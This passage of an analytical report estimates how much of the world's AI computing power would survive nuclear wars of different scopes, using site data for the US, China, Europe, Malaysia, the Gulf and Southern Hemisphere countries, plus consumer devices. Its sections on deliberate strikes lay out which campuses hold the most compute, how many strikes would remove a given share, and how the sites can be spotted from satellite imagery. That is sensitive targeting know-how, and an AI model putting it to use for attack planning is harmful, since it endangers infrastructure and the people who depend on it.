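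Still, the study is useful for the half of the stock that Epoch AI does not track. Epoch AI's list mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and those planned for less than about 100 megawatts. Older and smaller data centers are more likely than the new campuses to stand among offices and warehouses, so the urban pattern fits them better. The untracked half may consist of many fairly small sites. Epoch AI added 13 sites to its list from mid-September to early December, but its estimated coverage rose only from 44 to 46 percent, partly because the world stock was also growing.

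Many of Northern Virginia's data centers are around Ashburn, about 45 km from the Pentagon and safe from blasts in central Washington. But Ashburn is also roughly 35 km east of Mount Weather, a mountain bunker built to shelter senior officials. An attack on national leadership would probably include ground bursts on the bunker, and a west wind would blow the fallout over Ashburn.

### China

If China holds 10 percent of the world stock, it has about 4 million H100e. Very little of that is at known addresses. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems in a secretive industry.

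Since 2022 the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build data centers in the north and west, where land and electricity are cheap. Huawei's campus at Horinger, south of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the campus's computing power at 81,000 H100e, rising to about 104,000 when another building opens, probably in late December. The paper infers which buildings were running partly from moving fans and water vapor above the cooling towers. Alibaba had another 130,000 H100e at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, at the start of 2026. Together the two sites have about 5 percent of China's estimated total.

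Horinger is small by American standards, about a twentieth the size of Colossus 2. It also provides much less computing per megawatt, around 480 H100e compared with more than 1,200 in Abilene, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. That would be a disadvantage after a war, when electricity would be scarce.

Inland sites are far from the coastal cities that an attacker would hit in a cities-and-industry war. But China has also built its new missile silos in the inland north, including a field in the Ordos region some 300 km west of Horinger. If the United States attacked those silos with ground bursts, a west wind could carry fallout to Horinger. The smallest of the three wars might therefore be more dangerous for China's remote data centers than for those in Shanghai, just as fallout from an attack on American silos threatens Nebraska more than New York.

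How much of China's computing power survived would depend more on whether China fought than on where its chips are. In a war between only the United States and Russia, all 4 million of China's H100e might survive. That could be a tenth of the world's prewar computing power and a much larger share of what remained. American planners might not want to leave a rival in that position, and Chinese leaders would know it, so China's neutrality is far from certain.

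### Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

Europe's 5 percent comes to about 2 million H100e. Europe 2031 arrives at a compatible figure by adding up known and announced sites, which should reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Most of the computing power is in the Nordic countries, which have cheap electricity and cool air. All of them belong to NATO, but none has nuclear weapons or hosts American ones in peacetime, so they might not be attacked in a nuclear-forces war. An all-military war would be worse for them, because northern Norway, Sweden and Finland have airfields that NATO would use against Russia's northern bases.

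A data center campus at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, had 32,000 H100e in April 2026 and may have 470,000 by late 2027. Few places in Europe are farther from Russia, but the refinery and deep-water port at Sines could make it a target.

Japan and South Korea host large American bases, some on the outskirts of Tokyo and Seoul. Both countries could stay out of a war between the United States and Russia if neither side used those bases, but they probably couldn't stay out of a war between the United States and China. India has nuclear weapons but no alliance with the United States, Russia or China, and it would have strong reasons to stay neutral unless Pakistan or China attacked it. None of the three countries has enough AI chips today to change the overall result by more than a few percentage points.

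### Why one campus can outweigh a country

Colossus 2, a data center campus in Memphis, has nearly three-quarters as much computing power as all of Europe. Its survival could therefore affect how much computing power is left more than whether Britain, Germany and France were spared entirely.

A simple calculation shows how much this adds to the uncertainty. Suppose each of the five largest campuses has an even chance of surviving, independently of the others. On average 2.4 million H100e would survive. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically falls from that average, is half the square root of the sum of the squared sizes:

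½ × √(1.475² + 1.019² + 0.818² + 0.770² + 0.769²) ≈ 1.1 million H100e

If the same computing power were split equally among 500 sites, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be only about 0.11 million, a tenth of the figure for five sites. In reality, the survival of one site is not independent of the others, because one decision to attack cities or data centers would endanger all five at once. This makes the outcome even less predictable.

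An error of 1.1 million H100e is small compared with a stock of 40 million, and it hardly affects the estimate for a limited war. It matters much more when little else survives. If a war against cities and industry left 3 million H100e in the whole group of countries, half of them might be in a single building complex that survived by chance.

Computing power at the largest sites is growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year, compared with 2.6 times for the world total. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana will hold about 3.7 million H100e by the start of 2028, nearly as much as all of China has now.

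### The share that would survive

Deliberate strikes on data centers would exploit this concentration. The targets would be easy to find, because commercial satellite images show the outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and large substations that Epoch AI looks for. A military intelligence service would have better images and more staff than Epoch AI. Some sites would be harder to identify, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outdoor cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

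The amount of computing power destroyed per strike would fall quickly. Destroying the five largest campuses would remove about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Another 15 strikes would destroy the rest of the 20 largest in the United States and bring the loss to about 22 percent. Those 20 hold about 9 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's estimates and its projections for the autumn. Hitting all 99 tracked sites, a few of which are in neutral countries, would bring the loss to 46 percent. To destroy much more, an attacker would have to find hundreds of smaller data centers, many of them in cities it might be attacking anyway.

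In a nuclear-forces war, strikes on a handful of data centers that support nuclear command might lower the surviving American share by 5 or 10 percentage points. An all-military war could include strikes on many more sites, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the US armed forces. Those four companies and Meta owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An attacker might still strike only the 20 or so largest sites, which hold about 30 percent of American computing power.

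Without such strikes, if half of the computing power at risk survived, the surviving share at the sites in the table would be about 89 percent in a nuclear-forces war, 76 percent in an all-military war and 37 percent in a cities-and-industry war. The American ranges below are judgments based on these figures. They are wide because wind and warhead height could determine whether several large sites survive, and because the addresses of about half the chips are unknown.

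In the largest war with deliberate strikes, if the strikes removed the 46 percent of computing power at tracked sites and 20 to 60 percent of the rest survived, between 11 and 32 percent of the total would be left. The tracked sites may hold as much as 79 percent of the total, so the bottom of the range is 5 percent rather than 11.

The figures for the whole group of countries are based on the American ones. At the low end, China, India and the American allies lose the same share as the United States. At the high end, India and the allies lose the same share as the United States does in its best case, and China stays out of the war. All shares are rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

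| Scenario | Deliberate strikes on data centers | US share outside target zones | Share for all nuclear-armed states and allies | H100e, out of 36 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-forces war | No | 75–95% | 75–95% | 27–34 million |
| Nuclear-forces war | Yes | 65–90% | 65–90% | 23–32 million |
| All-military war | No | 55–85% | 55–85% | 20–31 million |
| All-military war | Yes | 35–75% | 35–80% | 13–29 million |
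| Cities-and-industry war | No | 20–60% | 20–65% | 7–23 million |
| Cities-and-industry war | Yes | 5–30% | 5–40% | 2–14 million |

The figures in the last column are based on an assumed stock of 36 million H100e. They would be more than a third lower if the world total were 25 million instead of 40 million, and more than a third higher if it were 55 million.

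## AI chips in neutral countries and the Southern Hemisphere

If the shares assumed for other countries are right, countries outside the nuclear alliances have about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power, or 3.6 million H100e. After a limited war, that would add little to what the nuclear-armed states and their allies had left. An attack on cities and data centers could leave those states with only 2 million H100e, and the neutral countries might then have as much computing power as all of them combined.

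The 9 percent is what remains after subtracting the American, Chinese and European shares, so any errors in those figures carry over to it. It may also be shrinking. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs analysis, puts the American share of added computing power at 78 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent since 2022. A better estimate has to start with the computing power in each remaining country, of which Malaysia probably has the most.

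### Johor, a large cluster in a non-aligned country

Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (The Star, 2025) reports that Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were straining its land, water and energy. Developers then moved across the border. According to AMRO, a regional economic monitor, Johor has about 80 percent of Malaysia's operating data center capacity. Yaacob (2026), in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*, cites the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield's count of 1,110 megawatts in operation in the first half of 2026. That figure includes data centers of every kind, many of which run few AI chips.

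The largest known AI site in Johor is a campus of ten buildings run by the company DayOne. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it holds 584,000 H100e and can supply its computers with 473 megawatts. The first two buildings, finished by the end of 2024, hold 34,000 H100e. Four more brought the total to 282,000 in January 2026, and the last four roughly doubled it.

That doubling assumes the last four buildings are running from October. In April they looked mostly complete, with some work continuing at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity.

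The type of chip matters almost as much. Epoch AI appears to assume that the two oldest buildings use H100s, which works out to 680 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest use Nvidia's newer B300s, at about 1,300. If the whole campus used H100s, it would hold about 320,000 H100e.

The number of AI chips in the rest of Johor is harder to estimate. Subtracting the 240 megawatts that were running at Nusajaya in the first half of the year leaves 870 megawatts in other data centers. If AI chips use between 20 and 50 percent of that power, at 700 to 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they add between 120,000 and 435,000 H100e.

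But the consultancies disagree about the starting point. Ong, in *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, cites another firm, JLL, for a figure of only 574 megawatts added around Johor Bahru in five years. Using that figure lowers the low estimate for the other data centers to about 50,000 H100e and gives a total for Johor of between 330,000 and 1,020,000 H100e.

Satellite images do not show the servers inside a building, which is a problem in Malaysia because smugglers have used the country as a route for sending chips to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* describes a pattern in trade records that would be consistent with roughly 100,000 smuggled H100e, at Nusajaya's cost of about $31,000 each. Some data halls in Johor may therefore hold less computing power than their cooling units suggest.

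Johor would probably not be hit in a war between the United States and Russia. Malaysia has no nuclear weapons and hosts no major American base. Its defense arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore commits the members only to consult one another.

The nearest likely targets are in Singapore, where the US Navy has a logistics command at Sembawang, roughly 25 km from the Nusajaya campus, and uses the naval base at Changi, roughly 45 km away. Both are much too far for blast or fire to reach the campus. A ground burst at either port could still send fallout over Johor if the wind blew from the east.

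A war between the United States and China would be more dangerous for the data centers in Johor. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* describes how Chinese companies, including ByteDance, have become important customers there. American planners who wanted to destroy China's computing power might see Nusajaya as part of it. But they would have little need to use a nuclear weapon on an undefended campus in a neutral country, since a few conventional missiles could disable it.

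Developers plan to build much more data center capacity in Johor, though none of it would count if a war began now. Cushman & Wakefield counts another 3,088 megawatts under construction or in planning, while TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites a pipeline of 8,542 megawatts and warns of limits on power and water. A single campus described in W.Media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner* (2026) would exceed all the capacity running in the state today. If half of the 3,088 megawatts went to AI chips as efficient as the B300, it would add 2 million H100e.

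### Country by country

Figures marked as measured in the table are Epoch AI's estimates of the chips at a particular site. The figures for Batam in Indonesia and for Melbourne come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data.

Most countries have no such site on record, so their figures are inferred from the power capacity of all their data centers. These capacities are rounded, and published estimates often differ by half. AI chips are assumed to use between 5 and 15 percent of this power, a lower share than in Johor because most of these data centers predate the AI boom. At 700 to 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that gives 35 to 150 H100e for each megawatt of total capacity.

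| Place | H100e | Basis | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 340,000–1,060,000 | Nusajaya measured; rest inferred | Strikes on data centers; fallout from Singapore |
| Indonesia | 100,000–145,000 | Batam measured (84,000); rest inferred from 400 MW | Fallout from Singapore |
| Singapore | 50,000–210,000 | Inferred from 1,400 MW | Ports used by the US Navy |
| Gulf states | 40,000–400,000 | Inferred from 1,000 MW; the top includes 253,000 only announced | American bases; missiles and drones |
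| Ireland | 40,000–180,000 | Inferred from 1,200 MW | Fallout from Britain |
| Switzerland | 20,000–75,000 | Inferred from 500 MW | Fallout from NATO bases |
| Austria | 5,000–20,000 | Inferred from 150 MW | Fallout from NATO bases |
| Australia | 100,000–270,000 | One Melbourne site measured (46,000); rest inferred from 1,500 MW | American facilities; attacks on cities |
| New Zealand | 5,000–20,000 | Inferred from 150 MW | Loss of trade |
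| Brazil | 30,000–135,000 | Inferred from 900 MW | Loss of trade |
| Chile | 10,000–45,000 | Inferred from 300 MW | Loss of trade |
| Argentina | 5,000–15,000 | Inferred from 100 MW | Loss of trade |
| South Africa | 20,000–75,000 | Inferred from 500 MW | Loss of trade |

The figures add up to 0.8 to 2.7 million H100e, including 170,000 to 560,000 in the six southern countries. Nusajaya alone could hold a third of the total, so the neutral countries depend on a single campus even more than the United States does.

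Some of the inferred figures could be badly wrong, because one new data center campus can have more computing power than the rest of a small country. Switzerland's best-known AI machine, the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed, more than half the low estimate for the country. In 2025, OpenAI and a local energy company announced a campus in Argentina of up to 500 megawatts, five times the capacity of all the country's existing data centers, but the announcement isn't evidence that any chips have been installed.

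### Foreign owners and foreign customers

The hardware at the measured sites is mostly new. The Batam campus has about 16,000 Nvidia B200 chips and 17,000 B300s, and the Melbourne site has 18,400 B300s. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. An AI that needed recent, well-connected machines could therefore find some in neutral countries, but only at a few sites.

Foreigners own or use much of this equipment. Oracle, an American company, probably owns the chips in Batam. Firmus, an AI cloud company that operates in Australia, owns the Melbourne site. The owner of the chips at Nusajaya is unknown. Pilz and colleagues point out that customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely, so a machine's location does not show who uses it. According to Epoch AI, American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, which makes neighboring countries attractive to them.

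A company from a neutral country can also own AI chips in the United States. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases buildings on the shore of Lake Ontario in New York State that hold about 72,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This report counts these machines as American because their exposure to warheads and power cuts depends on their location.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, also distinguish between where suppliers are based and where production or operation takes place, but for the whole AI industry. Swiss companies supply nine of the 137 inputs they list, but only one of the nine is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one input, while four are produced in Vietnam. Neither a supplier's nationality nor an input's location proves that a government controls the input.

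After a nuclear war, a government whose police guarded a data center would have far more control over it than a foreign owner whose head office had been destroyed. The government might still be unable to run the machines if they depended on control software in the owner's country.

### The strikes of March 2026

Formal neutrality can offer little protection, as the Gulf states show. On March 1, 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck". The third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power to equipment, and some areas needed fire suppression.

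Amazon divides its Emirati cloud region into three physically separate zones so that one accident cannot stop them all. Iranian drones knocked two of the three offline, and Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The outages affected banking, payments and other services, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* (2026). Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

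These were ordinary cloud data centers, and the reports do not mention how many AI chips they held. The attack still matters for the estimate because a few drones, each with a tiny fraction of the explosive power of a nuclear warhead, closed large facilities for a long time without flattening them. Many of the servers inside may have been undamaged, but they were useless without power and a sound building.

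Iran also had a plausible military reason to choose these targets. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*, though the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. Bahrain is home to the US Fifth Fleet, and American forces use large air bases in Qatar and the Emirates. The Gulf states would probably be safe in a war limited to strikes on American and Russian nuclear forces. They would be at serious risk if the strikes extended to all military targets or if Iran were drawn into the war.

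The danger will grow as neutral countries gain computing power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists a campus in Abu Dhabi, probably owned by G42 and meant for OpenAI, that had no computing power running on November 18. It was due to start with 253,000 H100e in December and may reach 2 million by early 2028. The latest satellite image Epoch AI used was a year old, so even the December figure is a forecast. If the plan succeeds, this site could hold more computing power than all the neutral countries together probably have now.

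### Neutral countries close to a war

Singapore is at risk both because it is small and because American ships use its ports. A fire from a single 475 kt warhead could cover 254 km², about a third of the country. An attack on only the naval base at Changi, on the eastern tip, might leave data centers in the west intact, but it would probably damage the power and water systems they share with the rest of the island. Batam, about 17 km from the base, would be outside the fire but well within reach of fallout.

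Ireland's data centers are mostly around Dublin, where American cloud companies serve customers across Europe. Britain's nuclear submarine base at Faslane is some 300 km to the northeast, and the usual westerly winds would carry its fallout away from Ireland. Switzerland and Austria face more risk from fallout, because each is within about 100 km of an Italian air base that stores American nuclear bombs. A ground burst at one of these bases with a south wind could make parts of either country dangerous for weeks. None of the three countries is likely to be a target, so most of their computers should survive even the largest war, but they depend heavily for electricity and trade on neighbors that might not survive.

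### Why the Southern Hemisphere might fare better

No country south of the equator has nuclear weapons, and treaties ban them from Latin America, Africa and the South Pacific. That leaves few military targets. The main exception is Australia, a US ally that hosts several American facilities. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, controls spy satellites and relays warnings of missile launches. A station at North West Cape sends messages to submarines. Bombers use the air base at Tindal in the north, and American submarines visit a naval base near Perth.

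Pine Gap could be a target even in the smallest of the three wars. But it is about 1,900 km from Melbourne and 2,000 km from Sydney, the two cities with the most data centers, so an attack on it would do little damage to Australia's computing power. Only an attack on cities would cause major losses. The Melbourne site in the table is about 10 km west of downtown, just beyond the nine-kilometer fire radius of a 475 kt warhead aimed at the center.

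Wind patterns would also give the Southern Hemisphere some protection from fallout. Winds blow mainly east and west, and a belt of rising air near the equator slows exchange between the hemispheres, so air near the surface takes about a year to mix between them. Most fallout would come down or decay long before then.

Soot from burning cities could get around this barrier. According to the theory of nuclear winter, soot that rose into the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain, could spread over both hemispheres within weeks and block sunlight for years. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated 150 million tonnes of such soot. The simulated world cooled by 7 to 8°C on average, by more than 20°C over large parts of North America and by more than 30°C over much of Eurasia. The Southern Hemisphere cools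 less in these models mainly because oceans cover about four-fifths of it, and water loses heat slowly.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated food production in such climates in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They fed the simulated weather into crop and fishery models, assumed that international trade stopped, and calculated how many people each country could feed. With 150 million tonnes of soot, calories from the world's crops fell by about 90 percent within three to four years, and more than 5 billion people could die by the end of the second year. With 5 million tonnes, from a small war between India and Pakistan, calories fell by about 7 percent.

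Australia did far better than most countries in the study's model. Without trade, wheat would supply about half of its calories, and spring wheat grew well in the model despite the cooler weather there. New Zealand also suffered less than most. However, the result for Australia depends on one crop and leaves out fuel and fertilizer shortages, and both countries would probably receive many refugees, according to the study.

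### The dispute over soot

These results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the product of the area that burns, the fuel per unit of area, the share of the fuel that turns into soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated both the fires and the climate for a war of 100 small warheads between India and Pakistan. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

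Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulated target, modeled on an Atlanta suburb, had much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city, and that the fire simulation was too short. Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that either outcome was possible, because the soot rose high and stayed for years where fuel was dense but washed out within weeks where it was sparse.

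In 2017, sunlight warmed the soot in smoke from Canadian forest fires, and the smoke rose from about 12 km to 23 km in two months. This supports one part of the theory, but it does not show how much soot a burning city would make. The 150-million-tonne case is close to an upper limit, because it assumes 4,400 warheads used on cities and industry. In the largest war considered here, each side would use hundreds of warheads on silos and airfields, where there is little to burn.

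The dispute over how severe a nuclear winter would be matters more for surviving computers in the northern neutral countries than for those in the south, which has few targets in either case. If the Los Alamos team is right, Malaysia could keep feeding itself with some difficulty, and Johor's data centers would be in a working society. If Robock's group is right, Malaysia and Singapore, which import much of their food, would face famine, though their data centers would be undamaged.

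### Islands with food but few chips

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) asked which island nations could keep a complex society going. They first checked which could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared those on measures of resilience such as energy, manufacturing and political stability. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best.

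Their closer study of New Zealand is less encouraging. The country grows far more food than it needs and gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric, geothermal and wind power. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, imports its liquid fuel, and makes few of the parts its machinery needs. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures in these systems could cause a rapid breakdown even if food were plentiful.

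The most likely refuges have very little AI hardware. New Zealand has at most about 0.05 percent of the world's stock, and Australia has less than 1 percent. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu probably have almost none. Most of the computing power in neutral countries is in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, which are closer to likely wars and depend more on imported food.

### The group's total

Epoch AI's site data provide a check on the country figures. The sites it tracks in Nusajaya, Batam and Melbourne hold about 715,000 H100e together. If Epoch AI tracks 46 percent of computing power in these countries, as it does worldwide, they have about 1.6 million H100e in total. The confidence interval for that share gives a range of 0.9 to 2.4 million, which is within the table's range of 0.8 to 2.7 million.

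The customs remainder of 3.6 million is higher, partly because it includes places missing from the table, such as Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico. Taiwan would be at the center of a war between the United States and China, so its machines might not survive. The remainder excludes Ireland, Switzerland and Austria because the customs-based calculation counts them with Europe, but they have less than 1 percent of the world stock.

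The world total of 40 million H100e assumed here looks sound enough to use as a base. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites hold about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's July figures. That implies a total of about 44 million.

Before any losses, the neutral countries and the Southern Hemisphere together have between 0.8 and 3.5 million H100e, or 2 to 9 percent of the world stock. The most likely figure is around 1.6 million, or 4 percent. If a very large war destroyed everything in the Gulf, Singapore and Australia, the other countries in the table would still have between 0.6 and 1.8 million H100e.

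## Consumer devices, ordinary servers and unsold chips

The totals so far cover only AI chips running in data centers. Epoch AI's figures exclude gaming graphics cards, phones, game consoles and ordinary servers, which together far outnumber AI chips. Consumer devices alone nominally have about 28 million H100e of computing power, compared with 40 million in data centers, but only about a quarter of the consumer total is in machines with enough memory to run a capable model.

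### Counting the devices

A gaming graphics card is a plug-in board with its own processor and memory. Jon Peddie Research reports that makers shipped 8.1 million for desktop computers in the third quarter of 2024 (*PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024) and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). If owners keep a card for five years, sales of 10 million a quarter put 200 million in use. Laptops with separate graphics chips might add 100 million.

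Counting game players gives a lower figure. tbreak's *Steam Estimated at 200 Million Monthly Users, Over 50% Larger Than PlayStation* reports an analyst's estimate that Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has 198 million monthly users. In Steam's November survey, Nvidia made 72.3 percent of the graphics processors and AMD 19.2 percent, according to Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*. If all of Nvidia's and half of AMD's are separate graphics chips, Steam's users have about 160 million of them. Many people with graphics cards don't use Steam, so the total is probably higher, and 230 million is a reasonable middle figure.

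A device's H100e should be based on its 8-bit speed, but 16-bit figures are easier to find for consumer hardware. The choice makes little difference because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (TFLOPS).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, but most cards are much slower. The most popular card on Steam, Nvidia's RTX 5070, has about an eighth of an H100's speed, and many players have older or cheaper ones. With an average of 60 TFLOPS, the calculation for graphics cards is:

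230 million × 60 ÷ 989 ≈ 14 million H100e

The other rows of the table use the same method. The lower figures combine the lowest count and speed, and the upper figures combine the highest count and speed.

| Device | In use (millions) | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 230 (160–300) | 60 (40–80) | 14 (6–24) |
| Laptops and desktops with AI processors | 250 (150–350) | 10 (5–20) | 2.5 (1–7) |
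| Game consoles | 130 (100–150) | 20 (15–25) | 2.6 (1.5–4) |
| Phones | 4,500 (4,000–5,000) | 2 (1–5) | 9 (4–25) |
| Total | | | 28 (13–60) |

The counts in the last three rows are rougher. I-Connect007's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* reports shipments of about 65 million PC processors a quarter. If a third of the PCs sold in the past three years can run AI software at a useful speed, that makes about 250 million. The console figure covers the PlayStation 5 and the current Xboxes. The phone figure is annual sales of 1.2 billion multiplied by a little under four years, the assumed time people keep a phone.

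An older estimate suggests that the figure for graphics cards is roughly right. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates from market revenue and prices that all graphics processors and TPUs totalled 4 billion TFLOPS, or about 4 million H100e at 989 TFLOPS each. But it uses 32-bit speeds, and recent gaming cards are about four times as fast at 16 bits, so the total could be as high as 16 million H100e.

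### Why the raw total misleads

Such totals can easily mislead, as estimates for phones show. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, argue that people could train large models together on their phones. They estimate that the phones sold from 2020 to 2024 have a combined speed of 9.3 billion TFLOPS, and that about 30 recent iPhones match one H100. At that rate, the phones would equal 156 million H100e, four times the computing power of all the world's AI data centers.

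The comparison uses the H100's 32-bit speed, 59 TFLOPS, but AI work mostly uses shorter numbers. At 16 bits, an H100 is about 17 times as fast as it is at 32 bits, while a phone's graphics chip is only about twice as fast, so matching one H100 would take around 250 iPhones. The estimate also implies that 2 billion phones were sold in 2024, when the actual figure was about 1.2 billion.

Even a corrected total includes many devices that cannot run a capable model, because the weights have to fit in memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes (GB), plus a few more for the text it is processing. Most phones have 6 to 12 GB, and the operating system uses some of that. Consoles typically have 16 GB but reserve part of it, and their makers block unapproved software.

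A model that fits may still be slow. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, the processor has to read all the weights the model uses for it. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory, therefore sets a limit:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card, reads about 1,800 GB of memory per second, so it can produce at most about 110 tokens per second with a 16 GB model. A typical AI laptop reads about 120 GB per second, which limits it to seven or eight tokens per second, slightly faster than most people read. An H100 is limited to about 210 tokens per second for one user, but it has enough memory to serve dozens of users with each pass through the weights. A gaming card has little memory left for additional users once it has loaded the model.

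### How many machines have enough memory

Steam's monthly survey is the best public guide to the memory on graphics cards, but its recent results are erratic. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* reports that in July 25.9 percent of the computers surveyed had 16 GB of graphics memory and 5.4 percent had 24 GB. By November the shares were 17.1 and 2.3 percent, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Players could hardly have switched to cards with less memory in such numbers in four months. Judd suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory.

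The July figures were probably too high. HotHardware points out that the most popular card available with 16 GB had a share of only 2.4 percent, including its 8 GB version. Steam may have counted ordinary system memory that some processors share with their built-in graphics. In August 2025 only 6.8 percent of players had 16 GB cards, according to TechRadar.

The November figures are therefore the better basis. Allowing for a few cards with 32 GB, about 20 percent of graphics cards have at least 16 GB, with a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent, and about 3 percent have at least 24 GB. Cards with more memory are also faster. At an average of 130 TFLOPS, those with at least 16 GB have:

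230 million × 20% × 130 ÷ 989 ≈ 6 million H100e

Other computers add less than a million. In some laptops and desktops, including all recent Macs, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so a model can use most of it. The Steam survey provides little information about these machines because only 2 percent of the computers in its January results were Macs (Valve, 2026). The table assumes that a fifth of AI laptops and desktops can provide a model with 16 GB, 8 percent with 24 GB, and well under 1 percent with 64 GB.

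| Memory available to a model | Machines (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 GB | 96 | 6.7 (2–17) |
| At least 24 GB | 27 | 2 (0.7–5) |
| At least 64 GB | 1–3 | 0.1 (0.05–0.3) |

No ordinary gaming card has 64 GB, so the last row consists of expensive Macs, workstations and small desktop machines built for AI.

### What one machine can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run open-weight models about as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, EXAONE 4.0 from the South Korean company LG, has 32 billion weights and in July 2025 scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024, and the best model in July 2025 scored 87 percent. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for such tests, so the lag in everyday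 work may be somewhat longer.

A more recent forecast suggests a much longer gap. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects that one RTX 5090 will be able to match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model of 2026, in about 18 months. Since January, the best open-weight models of any size have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Adding the two lags puts a single gaming card nearly two years behind the leading models.

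A high-end gaming card that survived a war in December 2026 could probably run a model as good as the best one available at some point between early 2025 and mid-2026. Someone would need to have downloaded the weights before the war or be able to get a copy. Cards with 16 GB of memory could run smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which needs about 11 GB for its weights at 4 bits each.

### Devices follow people

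About a quarter of the world's people live in cities of more than a million. Gaming computers are probably more concentrated there than people are, which would leave 60 to 70 percent of the computers outside large cities. Many big AI campuses are outside large cities too, but a single explosion can destroy a million H100e at one campus. The same computing power in gaming computers would be spread over millions of homes.

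Neutral countries also have a larger share of the world's consumer devices than of its AI chips, of which they have only about 4 percent. Countries outside the nuclear alliances have a little under half of the world's people and perhaps 40 percent of its phones. Their share of gaming computers is lower, probably 15 to 25 percent, because these cost more.

Within the warring countries, the share of people killed is a rough guide to the share of home computers in target zones. The next table starts from the American death rates in the 1970s studies and lowers some of them slightly because today's warheads are smaller. The data center columns repeat the ranges for all nuclear-armed states and their allies.

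| Scenario | Home computers outside target zones | AI data centers, no deliberate strikes | AI data centers, deliberate strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-forces war | 90–99% | 75–95% | 65–90% |
| All-military war | 75–90% | 55–85% | 35–80% |
| Cities-and-industry war | 35–70% | 20–65% | 5–40% |

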